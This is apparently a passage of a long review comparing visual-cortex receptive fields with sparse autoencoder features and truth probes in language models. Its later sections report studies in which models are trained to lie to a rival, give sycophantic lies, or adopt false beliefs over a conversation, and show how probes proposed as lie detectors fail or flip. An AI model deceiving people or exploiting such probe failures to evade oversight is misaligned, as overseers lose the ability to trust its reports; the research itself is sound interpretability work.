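The best defence of twins is that they make it much easier to look for a compact description. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes receptive fields with two parts, one where the neuron needs a particular pattern and one where it tolerates variations. To study how each part responds to fine and coarse detail, the researchers kept the best pattern in one part, filled the other with 10,000 different pieces of photographs, one at a time, and ran the images through their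 model. At half a second per image, showing these to a mouse would take over 80 minutes for one part of one neuron's receptive field. People can state the resulting rule in words, though it is longer than "vertical edge".

Conclusions from a twin still need checking in animals. Karantzas and colleagues relied heavily on models, and could check the models' accuracy at low firing rates only in neurons with more than minimal firing at rest. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that its twin placed receptive fields closer to the centre of the screen than a classical method did. The twin's estimate could be more realistic, or a side effect of the network's design.

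Even a perfect digital twin would mainly describe what makes a neuron fire. Many different images might produce the same firing rate, and the twin wouldn't show how the neuron's firing affects the rest of the brain.

### What survived

Neuroscientists still measure orientation preference and find it useful. Wang and colleagues measured orientation tuning in about 30,000 living neurons in three mice and in the model of those neurons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that its digital twin's orientation tuning agreed closely with measurements in animals. In monkeys, Carandini and colleagues report that the orientations and stripe widths that excite a V1 neuron seem to stay much the same whether experimenters estimate them with gratings or natural images.

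Some contextual effects are also stable properties of individual neurons. Ranson (2017), in *Stability and Plasticity of Contextual Modulation in the Mouse Visual Cortex*, imaged the same V1 neurons in mice twice, 14 days apart. In 60 excitatory neurons that responded strongly both times, the amount of surround suppression had a correlation of 0.86 between sessions, and preferred stimulus size had a correlation of 0.80. How closely a neuron's activity followed the mouse's running was fairly stable too, with a correlation of 0.64 across 383 neurons. A label for a strongly responding neuron could therefore include how much its surround suppresses it and still be roughly right two weeks later.

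These figures partly reflect selection, because Ranson required the 60 neurons to respond strongly in both sessions. Of the most active 20% of neurons in the first session, only 47% were still in the top 20% in the second.

Weakly responding neurons changed much more. In 48 of them, the preferred size shrank by an average of 18 degrees of visual angle, and the suppression index rose by 0.27. Ranson doubts that noise explains this, since the neurons mostly changed in the same direction and did not shift significantly within a session. The high-contrast gratings in the first session may have caused the change, which would mean that measuring the context effects altered those effects. If Olshausen is right about sampling, physiologists searching with a single electrode tended to miss the least active neurons, so the classic recordings may make V1 neurons look more stable than they are.

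## How does context reach a language model's dictionary features?

The text around a token can affect a dictionary feature at three points. Before the SAE runs, the language model has already mixed information from earlier tokens into the activation. Inside the SAE, a feature's strength can depend on how well other features account for that activation. Both of these affect when a feature is active. Later layers may also process the same direction differently depending on what else the activation contains, which would change what the feature's activity does.

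### Before the dictionary

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens by an operation called attention. In simplified form, attention updates the activation of token *t* like this:

x_t ← x_t + Σ α_ts V x_s

The sum runs over token *t* and the tokens before it. V is a fixed matrix. The weights α_ts add up to 1 and depend on how well the activations of tokens *t* and *s* match. After a few layers, the same word can have quite different activations in different sentences.

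Even the activation at a punctuation mark can carry detailed information about the words before it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, wrote sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Probes trained on the activation at the full stop in three language models identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy, although the full stop is the same in every sentence. They also trained SAEs with each feature tied to a known concept. Over 99% of the time, a feature such as "the subject is an actor" was more active on sentences with that subject than on others.

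Context can also determine whether a feature responds to a word at all. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One feature, labelled as related to coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This is contextual modulation in much the same sense as in V1, where the word corresponds to the pattern in the receptive field and the earlier words correspond to the surround.

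*From Input to Output* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a feature stayed at zero for every token in a scan of the vocabulary. The feature became active in a second scan of the same vocabulary with the word "Despite" added to the context. The first scan alone would have made the feature look dead.

Other features depend much more on particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that looked most like signs of reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and texts, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

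### How an SAE differs from cortex

Attention has a rough counterpart in V1, where horizontal and feedback connections bring a neuron information from the rest of the scene. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) used attention to model the effects of these connections in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*. They trained networks to predict how about 600 V1 neurons in two macaques respond to tens of thousands of photographs, and adding an attention layer improved the predictions. The receptive field mattered most for the overall pattern of responses, but the networks needed the surround to predict a neuron's strongest responses well.

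The SAE is less like V1. A V1 neuron receives signals from its neighbours and from later areas while it is responding, and its firing changes over tens of milliseconds as they arrive. A standard SAE computes every feature's strength in a single pass from the activation of one token. It has no counterpart to horizontal connections or feedback, because it receives nothing from the features at neighbouring tokens or from later layers. If two tokens in unrelated texts had exactly the same activation, every feature would have the same strength on both.

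| | V1 | Language model with a standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of context | The rest of the scene | Earlier tokens |
| Route | Feedforward input, horizontal connections and feedback | Attention, up to the layer where the SAE takes its input |
| What the context changes | The neuron's own firing | The activation, before the SAE encodes it |
| Competition between units | Inhibition during the response | A choice of the strongest features, or weights fixed in training |

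The single pass is faster than sparse coding but somewhat less precise, as *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out. It also makes features easier to investigate than neurons. Someone who has the activation and the SAE's weights can work out exactly why a feature was silent, whereas a physiologist seldom has more than a fraction of a neuron's inputs.

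### Treating each token separately

Because a standard SAE encodes tokens one at a time, its training takes no account of their order. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, proved that this amounts to assuming that the features on one token are independent of those on every other. Their proof starts from the training loss, which for a text of T tokens is a sum:

Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ]

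Here **z**_t holds the feature strengths on token *t*, D is the matrix of feature directions and R is the sparsity penalty. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths under a statistical model. The first term describes how likely the activations are, given the strengths. The second gives the prior, which is how likely the strengths are before anyone looks at the activations:

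P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

In a product with a separate factor for each token, the features on one token give no information about those on the next. The factors are also identical, so under the model the expected number of active features is the same at the start of a document as at the end.

A prior is a starting assumption that the data can override. If two neighbouring tokens have similar activations, a standard SAE will often give them similar features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a feature has been active, later activations stay more closely aligned with its direction than usual. But the loss does not reward the SAE for explaining neighbouring tokens consistently.

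Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, made the same point about image models, which split a picture into patches instead of tokens. They proved that shuffling the patches, along with their features, leaves the loss unchanged. In practice, a feature for grass or a staircase may fail to activate on some patches inside the object. They added a loss term that favours shared features between neighbouring patches. This recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data and made features of a real image model match whole regions better, though it reconstructed fine detail less well.

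Lubana and colleagues also measured how far real activations depart from independence. Using texts from a large general collection, they tested how much of a token's activation they could rebuild as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, they could rebuild up to 80% of the variance. They chose the weights using the current activation, so this figure measures how much of that activation lies in the space spanned by the earlier ones, not how well they could have predicted it. Some overlap would arise by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture about a quarter of the variance of an unrelated vector, but 80% is far more than that. The dependence also varied with position in the text, contrary to the assumption that every token follows the same distribution.

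The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also rose steadily through a text, but an SAE can use only a limited number of features at a time. Lubana and colleagues proved that if activations vary smoothly in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an SAE with low error must sometimes represent nearby activations with different sets of features, which they call support switching.

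Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one feature at a time. The SAE could limit its reconstruction error to about 0.09 by having a feature direction every 10 degrees. A point at 4 degrees then activates the feature at 0 degrees, and a point at 6 degrees activates the feature at 10 degrees. The two points are almost identical but share no features. Someone reading the feature labels would think the model had switched concepts.

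### Separating the predictable from the new

As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

An attention layer computes the predictable strengths **z**_p from earlier activations, using the current activation to weight them. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel strengths **z**_n. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the independence assumption does too. The scheme resembles predictive coding, with the novel part corresponding to the prediction error.

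The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, with the predictable part supplying 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's size. Lubana and colleagues then compared the two parts with standard SAEs in several settings where the context matters:

- **Stories.** They generated 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAE features showed little similarity even within an event, and tended to group tokens by word.
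- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take "the old man" as a person. Standard SAE features grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the predictable part grouped them correctly.
- **A new map.** They invented a network of links between everyday words and gave a model a random walk through it, 500 tokens long. The predictable part reproduced the layout of the network, and standard SAE features reproduced it only partly.
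- **Conversations.** In chats between users and an assistant, only the predictable part cleanly separated the two speakers and moved smoothly from early tokens to late ones.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself, because the predictable part is a mixture of past activations and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their past. The map provides a stronger test, because Lubana and colleagues also replaced the last token's representation in the network with that of another word and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictable part and for none with the other representations.

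The method also has practical limits. In a layer about 80% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part eventually dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may suit such late layers, where the model is preparing its next word. The usual labelling procedure works for the novel features, but the predictable part can have many active entries at once, and the team studied it mainly through similarity maps and plots instead of labels.

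*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a simpler approach, setting aside some features and training them to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead trains on the average activation over a whole stretch of text. One reason it gives is that features for broad concepts often activate at scattered positions in a passage. An overseer who checked a single token could therefore miss a concept that runs through the passage.

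### Competition inside the dictionary

How features compete depends on the type of SAE. They compete directly in an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest raw scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and a feature's raw score is 1.5. If the other scores are 1 and 0.5, the feature stays active with a strength of 1.5. If two other features score 3 and 2, its strength becomes zero, even though its raw score is still 1.5.

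In an SAE that uses a sparsity penalty instead, each feature's strength depends only on the model's activation and that feature's own weights. But training adjusts those weights to keep the total penalty low, so a feature can end up inactive on inputs where another feature represents the same information.

The best-known result of this is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). One feature seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A different feature, specific to "short", was active instead.

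A probe could still read from the model's activation that "short" starts with S. The feature for "short" had absorbed this information. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating this feature impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

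The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** a perpendicular direction for the word "short", both of length one. The activation for "snake" is **s** and the activation for "short" is **s** + **w**. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Features active on "snake" | Features active on "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
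| Separate features | "Starts with S", strength 1 | "Starts with S" and "short", strength 1 each | 2λ |
| Absorption | "Starts with S", strength 1 | "Short" only, strength √2, direction (**s** + **w**)/√2 | 1.41λ |

The saving is the same as for the single "red square" feature described earlier. The encoder can silence the general feature on "short" by giving it the weights **s** − **w**, which produce 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

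Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. When four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the more general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was active. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it.

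Any pair of concepts where one implies the other is at risk. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses pigs and mammals as an example, and also measures partial absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the same name for a reverse problem, in which one direction for "fruit" replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. In its simplified model, the change comes at a penalty of

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

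where *k* is the number of specific concepts present and α is the size of what distinguishes them. With three fruits and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. So the same model could have separate fruit features in one dictionary and a merged one in another, depending on a setting that the researcher chose.

### Is absorption like surround suppression?

In both absorption and surround suppression, a unit responds less to its preferred input because something else is present. In V1, that something is elsewhere in the scene, whereas for "short" it is another property of the same word, so the surrounding words need not matter. Absorption is closer to what happens when a bar lengthens in Zhu and Rozell's sparse coding model. Units that fit the longer bar become active in place of a unit that fits the short one, which is a form of explaining away.

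Absorption would be contextual in the V1 sense if the more specific concept came from earlier text. For example, a feature for false statements might not activate on false statements about money because a feature for financial fraud had absorbed it. The same sentence could then activate the false-statement feature in one conversation but not in another, where earlier text showed that money was involved.

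The effects also differ in size. A matching surround reduced V1 responses by about 40% on average, which leaves the neuron firing, but absorption can silence a feature completely. Lowering the threshold to catch weak activity would not detect a feature that has been silenced.

Surround suppression and absorption differ most in their cause. Surround suppression happens in the brain whether or not anyone is recording, and later areas receive the weaker signal. Absorption happens in the SAE, a tool that researchers add afterwards. The language model spells "short" the same way with or without an SAE, and another dictionary for the same layer may have its gaps in different places. Absorption therefore makes a label unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model's own representation of the concept depends on context.

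An observer can sometimes correct for absorption, as with the sparse coding units earlier. In the worked example, adding the general feature's strength to the specific feature's strength divided by √2 gives 1 for both "snake" and "short". But the observer has to know which specific features have absorbed the general one. The words on which a feature fails can look arbitrary, whereas suppression in V1 depends roughly on whether orientations match.

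### After the dictionary

A feature can also have the same strength on two tokens but affect the output differently. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, a + b − 1), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features in the SAE. The same increase in *a*, from 0 to 1, raises the neuron's output by 1 if *b* is 1 but has no effect if *b* is 0.

Because attention copies information between tokens, the effect of changing a feature at one token depends on whether later layers still use the information there. Chanin and colleagues could not use ablation to measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention had copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model answers, so removing a feature at the word had little effect. Zhang and McCoy saw a similar shift when they replaced activations from one sentence with those from another. To change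 which person the model named, they had to replace the activation at the subject in early layers but at the final token in late ones.

A label that describes only the trigger cannot show any of this.

### What labels leave out

Researchers had trouble interpreting single units before they used SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

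The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text, so this neuron was not unusual. Randomly chosen directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

BERT computed the neuron's activity in the same way for every collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the data. Each collection occupied its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lay close together within that region. The most extreme sentences in any direction were therefore likely to resemble one another and to differ from those in another collection. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. Some directions had more consistent meanings across collections.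 For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the neuron's activity rose.

The dictionary features that Ronge and colleagues studied raise a different problem, because here the text around a word really does change the response. Three features in neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 had labels that all mentioned coffee:

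| Shortened label | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| "Mentions of coffee and related terms" | Active on "coffee" almost regardless of the words around it, even among nonsense words |
| "Topics related to coffee" | Weakly active on "coffee" or "caffeine" alone, and most active when there was a reference to coffee nearby |
| "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Silent on "coffee" alone, but active on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |

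A reader would not expect these differences from the labels. The drinks feature may respond to anything someone drinks, while its label names only what people usually drank in the texts the labeller saw. If so, a better label might account for the differences, much as "edge owned by the object on its left" described some visual neurons better than "edge" did.

Some features were less sensitive to context than their labels suggested. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and was also active on "coffin".

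Ronge and colleagues also tested whether the labels distinguished similar features. For each of five coffee features in one layer, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list. Only two were. On the list for the wine and coffee feature, three of the other features were more active than it was.

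These are a few chosen examples from one small model, and the tests of context used only single words and short phrases. They cannot show how common such features are or how a long conversation would affect them. Ronge and colleagues also note that when a label fails, it is often unclear whether the labeller described a coherent feature badly or the feature combines several concepts.

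## Can a direction reverse its meaning during a conversation?

Chatbot conversations are often much longer than the short phrases in the coffee tests. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that seemed to separate true answers from false ones. After some conversations, the true and false answers to certain questions had switched sides. Researchers have proposed using such directions as lie detectors, so it matters whether the direction changed its meaning or was mislabeled from the start.

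### Measuring factuality

Lampinen and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective experiences).

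They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have chosen. They then trained a probe, a logistic regression, to tell right answers from wrong ones on 90% of the general questions, and kept the rest for testing. For an activation **x**, the probe computes a score

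φ = **w**·**x** + b

where **w** gives the direction and b is a constant. A positive score means "factual". To summarise a set of questions, they used the margin

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the answers are mostly the wrong way round. A conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally does not change the margin.

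In the first test, a short game, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of wrong answers followed. By the end of the game, the margin was negative even for general facts that the probe had not seen in training. A direction trained on questions about ethics also flipped.

The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to its training data, still labelling the answers by the facts, and retrained it. The new probe had to rank answers correctly whether or not the model was playing opposite day. They used this probe for the main factuality results that follow.

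### What changed and what did not

They then replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had written the chatbot's lines. One was a published conversation about whether the chatbot was conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases, the general facts stayed mostly the right way round, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The model's accuracy when it chose its own answers changed in a similar way:

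| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

The right answers about a language model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra results are easier to interpret.

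When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the margin flipped much as it had with the script. In another script, two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The team also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the chatbot criticises its earlier answers. The chakra margin then moved back towards the correct side but did not fully recover.

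Explicit fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed it, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

The flips were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba. They could not test the longer conversations on Qwen3 because it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right even without a conversation.

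They also tried steering with a different direction, trained on the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, it made the model say "yes" less often. In the consciousness conversation, it still made the model say "yes" more often. So the effect of steering can reverse during a conversation, but the experiment does not test the direction that the probe used at the answer word.

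All this evidence comes from a few conversations, chosen partly because they were dramatic, and the team did not identify the mechanism behind the flips.

### A new meaning or the wrong label?

The direction may have stood for factuality at first and later come to stand for something else. Or it may always have tracked something like "what the current speaker would assert". In that case, "factuality" was the wrong label, and it seemed right only because a chatbot normally asserts what is true.

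A language model has to keep track of what each speaker believes to continue a text well. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The argument between the two chatbots fits this account, because the speaker changed while the facts stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues also think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

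But "what the speaker would assert" can't be quite right. On opposite day the speaker asserts falsehoods, and the retrained probe had learned to rank the true answers higher anyway. "What the speaker takes to be true" does better, since someone playing the game still knows the facts. Here is where each label would place the true answer:

| Situation | Literally true | Speaker would assert it | Speaker takes it to be true | Retrained probe |
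|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | "True" side |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes | "True" side, by training |
| Chakra conversation, general facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | "True" side |
| Chakra conversation, chakra questions | Yes | No | No | "False" side |

Only the fourth column agrees with the probe in every row. Its label is similar to the richer label "edge owned by the object on its left" for a cortical neuron, which explained apparent reversals without any change in what the neuron stood for. But anyone can invent a label that fits known results, so the new label also has to predict the probe's readings in new conversations. Another possible explanation is that the retrained probe relied on a signal present only on opposite day, and otherwise tracked what the speaker would assert.

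To decide between these explanations, researchers need conversations in which what is true, what a character asserts and what the character believes are not all the same. For example, one character could sincerely believe in chakras, while another sells chakra healing knowing that it does not work. Both would assert the same falsehoods, so a probe that tracks assertion should give similar readings for both, whereas one that tracks the speaker's beliefs should flip only for the sincere character. If no single description predicts the original probe's readings across many such conversations, it would be fair to say that the probe's meaning changes.

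Researchers could also train a new probe on some of these conversations, labelling each answer by whether it is actually true, and then test the probe on the others without retraining it. If it still ranked true answers above false ones, the model would have a stable truth direction that the first probe had missed.

### Separating truth from what usually goes with it

Jayabahu (2026) ran a simple version of this experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for following this rule until it lied to the rival every time. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts cannot distinguish the two.

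Jayabahu evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with value 1 above a random case with value 0. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the order is completely reversed. When the model was talking to a rival, the probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000. The true value was therefore still present in the model's activations, although the first probe's result made it look lost.

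The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and it may have detected only a copy of the value in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore had the model compute the value by comparing two quantities. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of case still scored 1.000, though only in later layers.

Lampinen and colleagues had already tried much the same remedy by adding opposite day to the training data, but their probe still flipped in the chakra conversation. Separating truth from the expected answer in one situation evidently does not guarantee that they stay separate in another. Jayabahu's results also suggest this, since a probe trained on values given in the prompt fell to 0.282 when tested unchanged on values that the model had to work out.

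In ordinary question answering, a probe for correctness may actually measure whether the model judges its answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answer was right. Lu focused on cases where a model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one.

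A direction for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers above the endorsed wrong ones. Lu computed one by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87 for that order). The activations came from before the model was asked to judge its answer, so the probe could not have detected the judgement in the text. This is good evidence that a direction can have the wrong label even when its training data is labelled correctly. But Lu deliberately selected the conflicts, so the results do not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

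Other evidence suggests that truth probes don't just follow the speaker. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They applied a truth probe to falsehoods that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". When a system prompt described the figure, the model always adopted the identity, but the probe scored these falsehoods almost as low as ones that the figure would have rejected. The direction that best separated the two kinds of falsehood was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). In this case, the model seems to represent what the character would endorse separately from what is true.

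Playing Darwin may be more like telling a story, because the pretence is obvious. That would fit the weak effect of explicit fiction on Gemma, but the margin swung strongly in the argument between two chatbots, which was also a role-play. Differences in method probably don't explain the disagreement either. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues looked at the chatbot's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn. For now, "what the speaker takes to be true" explains Gemma's conversations better than it explains truth probes in general.

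### How well truth probes generalise

The word "not" can make a truth probe mistake true sentences for false ones and false ones for true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes made this mistake on almost all the negated sentences. By the middle layers, they worked on both plain and negated sentences. The early direction mostly reflected a mixture of truth and negation, so "truth" was the wrong label for it.

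Instructions also affect the best direction for truth. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, this direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Probes trained on simple facts also did badly when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes work over a wider range. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on statements about any one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user.

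The probes did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1, so a score close to 0.5 supports neither interpretation. When the team trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each of them. They describe its direction as general, but it cannot track literal truth alone, because one dataset counts true statements as lies.

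These failures could occur because a probe found the wrong direction or because context moves the right one. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied whether context moves the direction. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, both with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and measured the angle between the two differences. In four small models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and dropped sharply in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

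If a truth direction turns by an angle θ and keeps its length, the separation between true and false statements along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ. A turn of 60 degrees halves it, and a turn of 90 degrees removes it. Only a turn of more than 90 degrees reverses the order of true and false statements, as happened in the chakra conversation. The average changes that Adarsh and colleagues describe are therefore closer to weakening than to reversal, though individual statements could have changed more.

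Directions for personality traits also seem to change with context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which character the model is playing. Comparisons like this can mislead, because a new probe can differ from the old one even if the model's representation is much the same. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival cases, but a single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. This problem does not affect the flips in Gemma's conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues used the same probe throughout each conversation.

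### Does a feature have a meaning of its own?

Asking whether a direction changed its meaning assumes that it had one. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod doubts that dictionary features carry meaning in isolation and contrasts two views of meaning. In the first, features are the basic parts of meaning, so the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In the second, called holism, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. For a language model, the relevant relations are how close words lie to one another in its activation space.

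An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, which seems to favour the first picture. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, some strips would be interchangeable and you could rebuild many words from a shared stock, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Many real features do not look like parts of meanings either. In a dictionary for a small model, four features were noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, and the strongest was a feature for forms of the word "grow".

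Features also depend on the dictionary's size, because a larger SAE has more room for combined entries like the "red square" entry described earlier. Grindrod concludes that features have the same status as words and get their meanings from their place in the same network of similarities.

This is a good argument against treating a dictionary as a list of basic concepts, but holism does not by itself explain the flips. A probe's direction stays at the same distance from every other fixed direction throughout a conversation, while the activation for a particular answer, such as "yes" to a question about chakras, moves. Holism would imply a change of meaning only if the relevant relations included those between a direction and the activations a conversation produces, and Grindrod's argument does not cover that case.

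Lampinen and colleagues argue that their results should also worry people who use SAEs, because the usual way of reading a dictionary assumes that each feature means the same thing throughout a text. But they did not measure any SAE features, and a dictionary might behave differently from a probe, which has to fit everything into one direction. A dictionary could have one feature for what is true and another for what the current character believes. A conversation could then change which of them is active while both labels stayed correct.

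## Does a dictionary feature have the same effect in every context?

The coffee features showed that a label can misdescribe what activates a feature. Even when the label is correct, the feature's effect on the output may vary from prompt to prompt, which matters to anyone who hopes to change a model's behaviour by boosting or suppressing features. In the one layer where researchers have mapped these effects in detail, very few features pushed the output in the same direction every time.

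### One change, many effects

If feature *j* is active with strength zⱼ, removing it changes the activation by −zⱼ**d**ⱼ. The size of this change depends on the prompt, but the change always lies along the same line.

Later layers then turn the changed activation into output scores, one for each possible next token. For a small change, the effect on the scores is approximately

Δ ≈ −zⱼ J_c **d**ⱼ

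where J_c is a matrix that describes how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation in context *c*. If later layers only took weighted sums, J_c would be the same for every prompt, and so would the direction of the effect. But these layers also contain thresholds, attention and rescaling, so J_c depends on the rest of the text.

Even one layer can greatly rotate a change made to its input. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) describes a test in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in which researchers added a direction one layer earlier than usual. The resulting change in that layer's output had a cosine of only 0.18 with the change from adding the direction after the layer, so the two were about 80 degrees apart. Such a rotation makes steering unreliable only when it varies from prompt to prompt.

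### Unreliable steering vectors

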